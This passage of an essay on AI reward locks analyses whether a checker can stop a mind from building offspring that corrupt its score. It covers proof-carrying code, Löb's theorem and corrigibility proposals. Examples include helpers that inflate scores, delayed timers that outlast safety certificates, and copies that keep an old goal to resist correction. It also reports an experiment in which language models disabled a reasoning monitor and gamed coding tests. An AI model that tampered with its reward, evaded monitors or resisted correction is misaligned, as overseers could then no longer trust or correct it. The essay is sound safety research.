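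For the warehouse, the distinction suggests replacing the indexical rule "M must not write to the score" with a non-indexical one, "The score must equal the number of parcels delivered." The new rule covers a helper, a hobby club or a boulder that rolls onto a keyboard, so the makers no longer have to say which things are M's offspring. They do need a count of deliveries that M's creations can't corrupt, since a robot that keeps carrying the same parcel past the scanner would otherwise satisfy the rule. The new rule also doesn't cover the score of an unlocked copy. To cover that, the makers would have to specify which other minds' scores matter, which would again require a definition of M's offspring.

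### Three definitions of circumvention

The rule about deliveries fits the working definition of circumvention, which looks at effects. The makers could also look at the role that the lock played in M's decision, or at what M was trying to do. These give three definitions:

- **By effect:** Q circumvents L if running Q brings about what the makers meant L to prevent.
- **By counterfactual:** Q circumvents L if M would not have built Q without the lock.
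- **By intention:** Q circumvents L if M built Q in order to bring about what the makers meant L to prevent.

Suppose four warehouses have the same equipment, and each is run by its own locked mind. All four minds write the same program. It runs on a separate computer and sets every counter in the building to its highest value each midnight, which is a quick way to check that the displays work. One of the counters holds the mind's score.

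North's mind wanted to test the displays. It does not know that its score is among the counters, and it would have written the program with or without a lock. South's mind wanted a higher score, and without a lock it would have changed the score directly. East's mind also wanted a higher score, but it delegates everything and would have written the same program without a lock. West's mind tested the displays itself until its lock happened to cut off its access to the counters, and then it had to write a program instead. It does not know where its score is stored either.

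| Warehouse | Circumvents by effect? | By counterfactual? | By intention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Yes | No | No |
| South | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| East | Yes | No | Yes |
| West | Yes | Yes | No |

A checker that receives only the program must give the same verdict in all four warehouses. Whatever that verdict is, it is wrong in two of them under the counterfactual definition, and also in two under the intention definition. C lacks the relevant information, and no amount of computing power can extract it from the program's text. Undecidability is not the cause, since the program always finishes its nightly work within moments and C may understand it perfectly.

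Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to the counterfactual and intention definitions, as long as we treat them as properties of Q. The theorem concerns properties of the function that a program computes, and two copies of one program compute the same function. The undecidability results can apply to the effect definition, either through Rice's theorem or, where timing matters, through the direct proof about Q_T. But an effect depends on both the program and its surroundings. The same display test would be harmless in a fifth warehouse that stored the score somewhere else, so C needs a description of the building as well as the program.

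The makers could also give C a description of M. Whether M would have built Q without the lock is then a question about a program's behaviour, so undecidability applies again. C can simulate M without its lock and wait. If the simulated M builds Q, C has shown in finite time that Q is innocent by the counterfactual definition. If it hasn't built Q yet, C can't tell whether it ever will. This is the reverse of the effect definition, under which simulation could expose only guilty offspring. A deadline makes the counterfactual question much easier. If M built Q on its tenth day, C can simulate ten days without the lock and see whether Q appears, as long as it can also simulate the warehouse.

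But the counterfactual definition is a poor guide to what C should refuse. Suppose that M, if unlocked, would set its score to the maximum and stop work. Then M would never have written its route planners without the lock, so the definition counts them all as circumvention, even though they exist because the lock works. The makers could also require that a program have a forbidden effect before it counts as circumvention. That would exempt the route planners, but also the programs in North and East, which set the score to its maximum every night.

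The intention definition has a similar gap. It clears North and West, whose scores are as wrong as the others', and would also clear a rule like Eurisko's H59, which apparently arose without any intention to cheat. Makers who want an accurate score should refuse all four copies of the display test, so the effect definition is the right one for deciding whether Q may run.

M's intention still matters for what happens next. If C refuses North's program and explains why, North's mind can leave the score out of the test and resubmit the program. South's mind has a reason to look for another route, perhaps one that C can't analyse. The makers should be more willing to give North's mind the benefit of the doubt, but they can do that only if they can tell the two minds apart.

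### Finding the purpose in the creator

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) offer a definition that might help. They define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any valve, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. An earlier definition was based on how far an objective helps to compress a description of a system's behaviour. They criticise it partly because it considers only what a system actually does and could wrongly count such a rock as an agent.

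The main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse has a 0.7 chance of getting it by choosing right and a 0.3 chance by choosing left. To test whether the mouse goes right in order to get the cheese, the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn of the change. If the mouse now goes left, the location of the cheese was among its reasons. The full method represents both the choice and the rule behind it as variables in a causal model, then uses such experiments to work out which variables are decisions and which are the objectives they serve.

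A thermostat fails this test because an existing one would carry on as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally is not, because it is frozen. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

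This gives a partial answer to Armstrong's question about the boulder. Neither the boulder nor a robot with a fixed program would adapt, so neither is an agent by itself. But each is part of a larger system that is an agent if its creator would have aimed it differently in a different world. This also supports the claim that the purpose of a simple offspring lies outside its program. The display test would keep setting counters to their maximum even if high scores became worthless. But a successor with M's knowledge and aims could adapt by itself, so it would have purposes of its own. C might look for those purposes in the successor's program, but whether a program would adapt is a question about behaviour, and no procedure can answer it for every program. Even if C found the successor's purposes, they might not show why M built it.

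The makers can apply this test to M, although Kenton and colleagues do not discuss reward locks. They tell M that the score counter no longer affects its reward and see whether it still writes the display test. North's and West's minds would still write it, because they want to check the displays, but South's and East's would not. These results match the intention column of the table, including the two rows where the counterfactual about the lock gives a different answer. The test also handles route planners more sensibly, provided that M has some other reason to keep deliveries moving.

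This test works on searches as well as on minds that form intentions. If taking credit for discoveries had not raised a rule's Worth, H59 would not have risen to the top of Eurisko's list. The search and the rule together adapt to what is rewarded, so the test could find a purpose that screening for a guilty intention would miss.

The method works only if the experimenter can set and measure the relevant variables and M believes what it learns about the change. A mind that recognised the experiment could go on writing the display test to look innocent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) finds it arbitrary that whether the method detects an agent in the mouse example depends on whether the model represents the mouse's decision rule as a separate variable, since the models with and without that variable are essentially the same. The method also assumes that some variables in the model represent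 an agent's utility.

Foreseen side effects are harder to classify. Suppose North's mind learns where its score is stored, doesn't care, and runs the display test anyway. It passes the test about reasons, since it would have written the same program if the score had been worthless to it. But experiments have found that people tend to regard a foreseen side effect as more intentional when it is bad than when it is good. The makers may well feel the same about a mind that knowingly let its score go wrong. Philosophers have long disagreed about what intention is, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a paper on intention and instrumental goals in agents, cites Elizabeth Anscombe and Michael Bratman on the subject.

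A mind might also have mixed motives, wanting both to test the displays and to raise its score. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a continuous measure in place of a yes-or-no notion of agency, which suits such cases better. If the makers used such a measure to decide which minds to trust, they would still have to choose a cut-off, and a mind that knew the cut-off could give each helper enough honest work to keep that helper below it.

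## The case for allowing only what has been proved to keep the lock

The makers could shift the burden of proof from C to M. C would require M to submit each offspring with a proof that it keeps the lock, and would refuse any without a valid proof. C would then be sound but not complete, and the halting problem rules out only a checker that is both.

This helps because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which either is an axiom (an accepted starting point) or follows from earlier statements by fixed rules. C can check it line by line and is certain to finish. To find a proof, M might have to search through longer and longer lists, and the search would never end if no proof existed. Some harmless offspring must have no proof of harmlessness. Otherwise C could clear every harmless offspring by running such a search, and harmlessness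 would be semi-decidable, which it is not.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula, then at Carnegie Mellon University, developed a practical version of this idea in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). He wanted a computer to be able to run a stranger's program safely. If M is the stranger, the method has five steps:

1. The makers publish a safety policy, which lists what an offspring may do and which axioms and rules a proof may use.
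2. M writes an offspring Q and attaches notes to its loops, stating facts that remain true on every pass.
3. A simple program reads Q's code and produces a formula called the verification condition. If the formula is true, Q obeys the policy.
4. M finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to Q.
5. C produces the formula again from Q's code, so that M can't substitute an easier one, and checks the proof against it. If the proof is valid, M may run Q.

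Suppose M's score is in memory cell 5000 and the policy lets Q write only to cells 1000 to 1999. Q is a route planner that runs forever. On each pass it writes to cell 1000 + *i*, where *i* counts up from 0 to 999 and then returns to 0. M's note contains the claim that *i* is always between 0 and 999. The formula requires three things: *i* is in that range at the start, each pass that begins with *i* in the range also ends with *i* in the range, and every such *i* leads to a permitted cell. A finite proof of all three covers every pass, so it can clear Q, which no finite simulation could do because Q runs forever.

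The check doesn't depend on M being trustworthy or on C matching M's abilities. If M alters Q after writing the proof, C will derive a different formula. Either the proof fails, or it also proves the new formula, in which case the altered Q obeys the policy too. M's reasons for building Q make no difference. The makers still have to trust the program that produces the formula, the axioms, and their own description of how the computer carries out instructions.

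Necula and Peter Lee had tried the method in 1996 on packet filters, small programs that select network messages for an operating system. The policy confined each filter to the message and a small working area of memory. Once a filter passed the check, the system could run it without monitoring its memory use.

### Building offspring from proven parts

M might find it tedious to write a new proof for every offspring. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, the published version of their undecidability argument, propose starting with a finite stock of models and operations that engineers have proved safe. The operations must also preserve safety when combined. Anything M built from this stock would then be safe by construction, so C would only have to check the record of how M built it.

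The difficult part is proving that safe components stay safe when combined. One component might read a cell number from a file, and another might write a 7 to whichever cell it is given. Neither alone changes M's score, but together they could overwrite it.

Melo and colleagues also describe a way to make almost any model safe without analysing it. They wrap the model in a filter that passes each input and output to a judge function, which represents the makers' objective. If the judge rejects an output, the filter replaces it with a dummy output that the judge accepts. In the warehouse, the filter could block any message from Q that would write to the score. But if Q's output is a program, the judge must determine whether that program gets round the lock, the same problem C faced. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

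The filter also works only if the model finishes, since otherwise there may be no output to judge. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes, but an agent that runs the network in a loop may not. Melo and colleagues would therefore force every system to reach a final state, for example by stopping it after a set number of steps. They give 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable limit. At a billion steps per second, a system would take about 38 million years to reach that limit, so C could not find out what Q does by running it to the end.

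Melo and colleagues argue that a system's alignment becomes decidable once the system is certain to halt. This is true if the system has only finitely many possible inputs, because a checker can try them all, but it is not true in general. Suppose that Q halts every day, but on day *n* it tests the *n*th even number from 4 upwards and writes to the score if that number is not the sum of two primes. Predicting whether Q will ever touch the score then means settling Goldbach's conjecture. The requirement to halt therefore has to cover Q's whole life, and the lives of any programs that Q leaves running when it stops. Even then, as Melo and colleagues stress, halting makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned but doesn't make the system aligned.

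### Making offspring inherit their creator's values

Nayebi applies safety by construction to how agents create other agents. He defines the action that starts a new agent, called *spawn*, so that the new agent inherits the values of the old one. The five values, in decreasing order of weight, are waiting for human approval, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The gaps between the weights are large enough that success at the task can never compensate for violating any of the other four.

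His Theorem 3 limits the probability that such an agent will act without approval, lie or take an irreversible step at any point in *T* rounds. The limit depends on ε, which combines errors in the values the agent has learned with errors in its planning. If there are no errors, the probability is zero. Otherwise it is at most

ε × C_Δ × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

where C_Δ depends on the gaps between the weights, and γ is a discount factor on later rewards, as in Armstrong's gridworld.

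Nayebi's online summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, emphasises that the probability of failure grows linearly with the errors. But the sum in brackets grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If γ is 0.05, ten rounds multiply the errors by more than 500 billion.

The theorem's conditions require γ to be about that small. One is that the safety margin for avoiding irreversible effects must exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where W is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight scaled by its largest possible reward. The margin is always smaller than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, and W is more than four times that weight because the three values above it all have larger weights. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. Nayebi gives a less strict limit of at most 1/3, apparently because he considers raising one weight at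 a time without raising the larger ones to keep them in order. For higher values of γ, he suggests capping the rewards.

This restriction may come from the method of proof rather than the design. A commenter on Nayebi's summary objected that an agent with strictly ranked values would in practice attend only to the first, unless it could be certain how its actions would affect that value. Nayebi replied that the four safety values are tests of a single step, and that the agent satisfies the first in each round by waiting for approval, without needing to predict the future. The commenter agreed that this works in the formalism but thought it would be hard to build a real AI that was short-sighted in the right way.

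For a reward lock, the greater weakness is that Nayebi assumes inheritance instead of proving it. Definition 5 requires spawned agents to be corrigible, and *spawn* passes on the values by definition, but the proof of Theorem 3 has no separate step about what the spawned agents do. M could also create something without using *spawn*. Nayebi's list of possible actions includes *write*, so M could write a program to a file and wait for another computer to run it. To prevent this, the makers would have to say which uses of *write* count as creating an offspring, and Armstrong found no general way to do that.

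### Certificates for a limited time

No procedure can judge every agent for all time, so Nayebi's Proposition 5 sets a limit of H steps. It concerns agents with zero chance of doing B, a behaviour that violates corrigibility, within those steps. He claims that a verifier can identify such agents in a reasonable time if H is not too large compared with the length of their description. The verifier simulates the agent many times, adds random noise to each result to protect private data, and declares the agent safe if the average rate of violations is below one quarter.

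The procedure in the proof does not establish that the chance is zero. Nayebi takes enough samples for the average to be within one half of the true probability, so an agent that passes might still violate corrigibility more often than not. More samples would improve the estimate but could not distinguish a very small chance from none. For example, M could build a helper that guesses a random 20-digit number and writes to the score only if the guess matches a number in its code. It would pass almost any feasible number of simulations. The makers could reasonably tolerate the helper if it ran once, but not if M ran enough copies.

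A delayed circumvention can pass the test even without chance. Suppose Q_T contains the five-state machine that runs for more than 47 million steps. A certificate that covers a million steps would be correct, but Q_T would still write to the score later. If M knows H, it can do the same by giving the helper a timer.

Nayebi's answer is to repeat the check before each certificate expires, in what his summary calls "verification-and-refresh cycles". This defence is stronger because B includes disabling the off switch. If the certificate is correct, the makers will still be able to stop Q when the certificate expires. They can then inspect Q's state, including how close any timer is to going off, and either issue a new certificate or shut Q down. But each check must also cover everything Q has made since the last one, because a program Q left on another computer may keep running after Q stops.

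### Why a mind may be unable to trust its own kind of proof

Creators that make other creators pose a further problem. Suppose M wants to build a successor that will approve its own offspring by proof, just as C does. M must prove that this successor will never approve anything harmful. If both minds use the same proof system, M generally cannot do this by arguing that the successor will approve only what it has proved safe.

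The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a proof system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and let Prov(φ) stand for the statement that T proves φ. Löb's theorem, as *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives it, is that if T proves "Prov(φ) implies φ", then T proves φ. The proof is short:

1. Using a technique of Kurt Gödel's, construct a sentence S that T can show is equivalent to "Prov(S) implies φ".
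2. T can show that Prov(S) implies Prov(φ). If T proves S, it also proves "Prov(S) implies φ". It can prove Prov(S) as well, by checking its own proof of S. Putting these together, it proves φ.
3. By assumption, T proves that Prov(φ) implies φ. So T can show that Prov(S) implies φ.
4. The last statement is equivalent to S, so T has proved S.
5. T can therefore prove Prov(S), and φ follows by step 3.

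*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) draws the consequence that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only "when it already knows the answer". In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed why this matters for minds that build other minds, and called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Their argument does not concern reward locks, but it applies to M and a successor Q as follows:

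1. M may build Q only if it can prove in T that everything Q does will keep the lock.
2. M can't go through Q's actions one by one, because Q will meet situations that M can't foresee. Q may also be more capable than M, which is the case that Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), are most concerned with.
3. M does know Q's design. Q takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action keeps the lock.
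4. To conclude that Q's actions really will keep the lock, M needs the principle "If T proves that an action keeps the lock, then it does."
5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this principle for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action keeps the lock. If T proved the principle for every action, it would also prove that writing to the score keeps the lock.

M can complete the argument if Q uses a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be T with an added axiom that whatever T proves is true. If M reasons in T₁ and Q reasons in T, M can prove that Q's conclusions are correct. But Q must then give its offspring a system weaker than T. According to *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an agent can trust only an agent with a strictly weaker reasoning system. If M starts with ten such axioms stacked on T, it can pass on nine, and its descendants will have none left after ten generations.

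The makers can avoid much of this by keeping C outside M and all of its descendants. The policy could then require just that Q run nothing C has not approved. M can prove this from the way Q launches programs, without proving that T is sound. The makers would have to believe that T is sound, but not prove it in T. The drawback is that no descendant could replace C with a checker that used a stronger proof system. C would also have to stay in place for good, and M's proof would have to cover every way Q could get a program running.

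### Repairs to the obstacle

Researchers who want minds that can improve their own reasoning have looked for other solutions. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses *tiling* to mean that an agent creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. One proposal, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same proof system by measuring safety in steps. Each generation aims to keep the lock for κ more steps, where κ is a number that no generation learns. The proof system includes a principle that anything it proves about κ is also true of κ − 1. If Q proves that its plan keeps the lock for κ steps, M can therefore conclude that the plan keeps the lock for κ − 1. M takes one step before Q takes over and can check that step directly, which brings the total back to κ.

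A discussion under *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a forum post from 2014, confirms that such agents can always tile, provided their goals take the form of staying safe for a limited number of steps. That form suits a lock that forbids an event, such as an outside write to the score, because a breach happens at a particular step. It suits a goal such as "deliver this parcel eventually" less well.

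Goals of that second kind also raise the procrastination paradox. If every generation could fully trust the next, each could prove that a later one would deliver the parcel, and none would deliver it. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a 2015 post by Abram Demski, reports that parametric polymorphism and another construction, the consistency waterfall, avoid both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle. Demski still does not consider the wider problem solved, partly because an agent's trust in its own reasoning raises similar difficulties.

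Other work changes the logic. The proof of Löb's theorem relies on three rules about provability, one of which is that if T proves a statement, T also proves that the statement is provable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that many standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and presents two that avoid it. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a notion of what an agent may assert, separate from what is true. Weaver finds self-modification harder than ordinary self-trust, because an agent has to endorse any judgement its successor might make. He suggests letting the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean a kind of lock restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

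Limiting a mind's resources doesn't remove the obstacle. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

Giving up certainty may be more promising. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility will preserve their properties. But according to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of working notes that follows up their results, any error in an agent's knowledge of its future choices carries over in full to the guarantee. Even small doubts about a lock can build up over generations. If each generation has an independent 99.9 per cent chance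 of passing the lock on intact, the lock has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand generations.

### What the proof is about

If M supplies a correct proof and C checks it without error, the makers know that the statement follows from the axioms. But they also need the statement to capture the lock's purpose and the axioms to describe the warehouse accurately.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) includes both requirements in its proposal. A guaranteed safe system has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out. For M, the world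 model would describe the warehouse, and the specification might be that the score always equals the number of parcels delivered.

A narrower specification is easier to prove but covers less. The policy in the memory example lets Q write only to cells 1000 to 1999, which protects cell 5000 from direct writes. It does not stop Q from repeatedly sending a robot past the scanner with the same parcel, which would make the score wrong even though the proof was valid. Similarly, the display test from the four warehouses could come with a perfect proof that it writes only to counters.

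The broader specification covers the robot only if the world model includes robots, parcels and scanners. Even a model of a single computer can leave out something important. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that rapidly and repeatedly reading certain rows of a common type of memory chip could flip bits in neighbouring rows. On such a chip, a program might corrupt M's score without writing to it. A proof based on the usual description of memory, in which reading a cell changes nothing, would not cover this case.

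Better models can remove particular gaps, but a complete model is out of reach. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an agent inside the world needs a model that fits within that world, so it cannot represent every detail of its environment. Bill Hibbard makes the related point in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that agents based on logical proof still have to assume how likely different environments are, and any mistake in that assumption carries over into their proofs.

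Andrew Dickson develops this into a criticism of the whole programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs concern symbols, so we can prove results only about an approximation of an AI's effects on the physical world. The criticism is strongest against promises to prevent harm in general, which might require a model of human bodies and societies. A reward lock requires much less modelling. The makers could keep the score on a separate machine with a single input, model that machine in detail, and shut Q down if the warehouse departs from the model's predictions.

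Requiring a proof works less well when people supply some of the reward, as Lenat did for Eurisko, because the world model would then have to predict what would persuade them. If M's goal is a higher score, it also has a reason to look for offspring that satisfy the specification but still corrupt the score, much as Eurisko exploited the rules of its naval game.

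## The case for removing the wish to get round the lock

C has to guard against scrambled code, hidden timers and proofs of the wrong statement mainly because M would gain from an offspring that gets round the lock. The makers could instead try to build an M that would gain nothing from such an offspring.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue more generally for removing an AI system's wish to resist its programmers. A system with that wish will search for ways to resist, and they consider any code that runs such a search dangerous, even if everyone expects the search to fail. They compare restraining such a system to installing a cooler in a toaster because it burns bread. In their 2021 work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues similarly do not expect locks, such as isolating or encrypting the reward process, to keep working as agents become more capable,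 because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences.

### Future scores and present standards

Suppose M is planning the next ten days and can deliver 100 parcels a day. It is also considering two projects, each of which would take up the first day and end deliveries. One is to build an unlocked successor that would set its own score to 10,000 every day. The other is to build a robot that would carry the same parcel past the delivery scanner 500 times a day.

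| Plan | Total score | Parcels scanned | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep delivering | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Build the successor | 90,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Build the robot | 4,500 | 4,500 | 0 |

If M maximises future scores and counts its successor's score as its own, it will build the successor. But M might instead judge every plan by its current utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. If that function counts parcels delivered, the successor has no value to M, so M keeps delivering parcels. The successor would be satisfied with its 90,000 points, but M doesn't judge plans by the successor's standard.

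If today's function counts scans, M still has no use for the successor, but it will build the robot. Judging by a present standard removes the reason to change that standard, but not the reason to feed it false information.

### What the theorems show

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turn this contrast into theorems. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and also chooses the policy (the rule for selecting actions) or the utility function that it will use next. It can make any such change at any time, so nothing resembling a lock restrains it. They compare three kinds of agent:

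- A *hedonistic* agent values each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but plans as if its present policy would stay in charge whatever changes it made.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and takes into account how a changed version of itself would behave.

Utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and γ is again a discount factor. A hedonistic agent that switches to a utility function that always returns 1 can expect a total discounted utility of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. No plan can be worth more, so the switch is optimal no matter what the agent then does in the world. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself and may damage itself by accident.

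The realistic agent makes only harmless changes. Suppose a new policy would act worse, by the original utility function, after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation some probability, it expects less value from adopting that policy than from keeping the old one. An optimal agent therefore rejects the new policy, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. In an example from the paper, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it replace its utility function with "return 1". The hedonistic agent uses the bug, but the realistic agent leaves it alone because it foresees that its future self would play worse chess.

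Hibbard (2012) proved an earlier version of this result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His Proposition 4 shows that an agent will never replace its own policy if its discount factor is constant, its environment cannot read or write its program, and it changes policy only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop the last assumption. They point out that Hibbard's result shows only that *some* optimal policy does not modify itself, which is true even of ignorant agents. Makers who want a guarantee need to know that this holds for *every* optimal policy, apart from harmless changes.

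Everitt and colleagues (2021) examine the same design, which they call current-reward-function optimisation and credit to Jürgen Schmidhuber. In a gridworld, an agent earns reward for bringing objects to a goal area. Its reward function wrongly favours rocks over diamonds, but is corrected if the agent walks past the user. Certain floor tiles also let the agent alter the function. A standard agent uses the tiles to make both objects valuable, then collects both. An agent that judges outcomes by its current function, and foresees how a change would affect its later behaviour, avoids both the tiles and the user and keeps collecting rocks. A third agent also judges outcomes by its current function but plans as if that function would never change. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

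These conclusions assume that the reward function does not affect the world directly, that it carries no information about what will happen next, and that rewards depend on the state of the world, not on which function is installed. The first assumption fails if others can inspect the function, because the agent might then alter it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

False inputs need a separate remedy. Hibbard proposes calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations. In one of his two examples, an agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts a changing variable. It averages 0.875 with a clear view, but only 0.5, the same as guessing, if it replaces its observations with false ones. An M that judged by its beliefs about deliveries would likewise gain nothing from the robot, because it would know that the parcel had never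 left the building. But Hibbard gives no general proof, and Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may exploit the misreadings.

The makers must also give M the right utility function. If M learns its goal from the scores it receives, nothing it observes can refute the idea that the score itself is the goal, a difficulty that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne described.

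### From changing oneself to making others

None of these results was designed for a mind that makes other minds. Hibbard's proposition and the 2016 theorem concern changes that an agent makes to itself. The 2016 model leaves out changes by others to the agent's utility function, and Hibbard assumes that the environment cannot write to the agent's program. A helper that rewrites M's reward code from another computer is part of M's environment, so neither result covers it. In the 2021 model, the reward function can change through the state of the world as well as through the agent's direct actions, so the model can represent such a helper, although the paper does not discuss one. The model does not represent a successor or a copy with its own reward function.

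The argument extends fairly easily to these cases, because an M that judges by its present utility function treats building an offspring like any other action. M will do it only if the expected result is at least as good by that function as the alternatives. If the function counts parcels, building the unlocked successor fails this test. But M has to predict what its offspring will do, and it is no better able than C to work out whether an arbitrary program halts.

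M may also unintentionally build an offspring that gets round the lock. An M that cares only about parcels is indifferent to its score, but it might still write the display test from the four warehouses, which sets every counter to its maximum at midnight and delays no deliveries. A change of motive would have stopped the minds in South and East, which wanted a higher score, but would have made no difference in North or West.

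Even so, a checker can deal with accidents much more easily than with a determined search, because its rare errors matter far less when M is not looking for them. This also holds when M generates thousands of candidates and keeps the best, as long as it ranks them by parcels delivered. If it ranks them by recorded score, the search will favour programs like Eurisko's H59 whatever M wants.

If M judges outcomes by its present utility function, it has a different reason to build offspring its makers don't want. Suppose the makers discover that this function counts parcels left at the wrong address, and decide to correct it. Judged by its present function, M will do worse after the correction, so it might build a second mind elsewhere that keeps the old function and carries on. That mind need not raise anyone's score falsely, so it might not circumvent L, but it would leave the makers unable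 to correct their mistake. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in their 2016 paper, where they list resistance to modification as the main risk of realistic agents.

### Passing the property on to descendants

Soares and colleagues introduced corrigibility to deal with this resistance, and they require that a corrigible agent create new agents only if those agents are corrigible too. In the simpler case of a shutdown button, they ask for a utility function that makes the agent shut down when people press the button, not prevent them from pressing it or cause them to press it, build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise get on with its task.

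Soares and colleagues show how easily the second and third conditions conflict. Suppose M expects a utility of 100 from carrying on with its work. If the makers set the value of shutting down at 20, M may give up some utility to keep them away from the button. If they set it at 200, M may misbehave to make them press it. Setting the two values equal removes both incentives in a simple model, but the researchers knew of no utility function that met all five conditions.

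Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, claims to provide one for nearly any goal. The method gives the agent a free choice, as part of every action, between accepting and refusing any change to its goal that people send through an approved channel. Suppose that an agent can go straight to its target, or can first make a detour to press a button that blocks shutdown requests. Under its original goal, going straight there is worth 10 if it refuses requests and 6 if it accepts them, because a request may stop it on the way. The detour is worth 9 in either case. The transformation then works as follows:

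1. Value each route as if the agent were going to refuse. The direct route is worth 10 and the detour 9.
2. Pay the agent that value for choosing the route, whether or not it actually refuses.
3. Add a small bonus, say 1, for accepting.

The best choice is now to go straight to the target and accept any request, for a total of 11. Blocking requests now wastes time, because the agent could have refused them without penalty, and refusing them forfeits the bonus. The agent cares only about the reward for its current decision, which arrives before the action takes effect, so a later change to its goal cannot increase that reward.

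Hudson extends the method to what the paper calls *recursive corrigibility*. A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and gives the agent an incentive to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible, so the requirement covers every later generation. Hudson gives the agent the power to refuse changes to its descendants as well as to itself. Without this power, it might avoid building correctable helpers because someone could later redirect them. Hudson then penalizes every action that creates an agent without recursive corrigibility. The penalty is larger than the gap between the best and worst actions available, so no advantage can outweigh it. Hudson proves that the new goal is recursively corrigible under these conditions.

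The proof assumes that the set of actions that create non-corrigible agents is known. Hudson says that fully defining which actions create agents is "beyond the scope of this work", and suggests that in the short term the set could be approximated by actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

The original problem returns here, because C was supposed to identify the forbidden creations. Let M write a version of Q_T that, if T ever halts, starts a mind that ignores shutdown requests. Writing this program belongs in Hudson's set if and only if T halts, so no procedure can correctly sort every program M might write. Nayebi avoids needing a list by defining agent creation as an action that automatically passes on values, but M can write programs without using that action.

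An approximate list might still be useful. Soares and colleagues are sceptical of penalties, including one for building agents without shutdown buttons, because a penalty encourages an agent to search for something just outside the definition. Hudson's design weakens that incentive. Since the calculation assumes that M can refuse changes to its descendants, a correctable helper is worth as much to M as an equally capable uncorrectable one. M then has no reason to search for gaps in the list or to avoid them. If the list misses an easy way to build an uncorrectable helper, M may use it just because it is easy.

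### Accepting correction without giving up the wish

A corrigible M may still want to get round the lock. Hudson's transformation preserves the actions that the original goal favoured, except those that block correction. If M's original goal was to maximise its future score, a helper that inflates the score is highly valuable under that goal, and the transformed M receives a high reward for deciding to build it. M will let its makers correct it afterwards if they notice what it has done.

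In one of Hudson's experiments, three language models received coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so about 73 per cent of the time. When the instructions gave them the transformed goal instead, the figure fell to 1 per cent. But they still exploited the tests in about 92 per cent of cases, about as often as when nobody had mentioned disabling the monitor. Hudson counts this as the intended behaviour, since the transformation is supposed to leave the original goal in place. The result is evidence about prompts, because Hudson had not trained the models on the new goal. None of the paper's three experiments tested whether an agent's creations were corrigible.

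To remove the wish and still be able to correct their mistakes, the makers would need to combine the two ideas. M's original goal would have to be about parcels, so that a false score was worthless to it, and M would have to let the makers change that goal if it turned out to be wrong.

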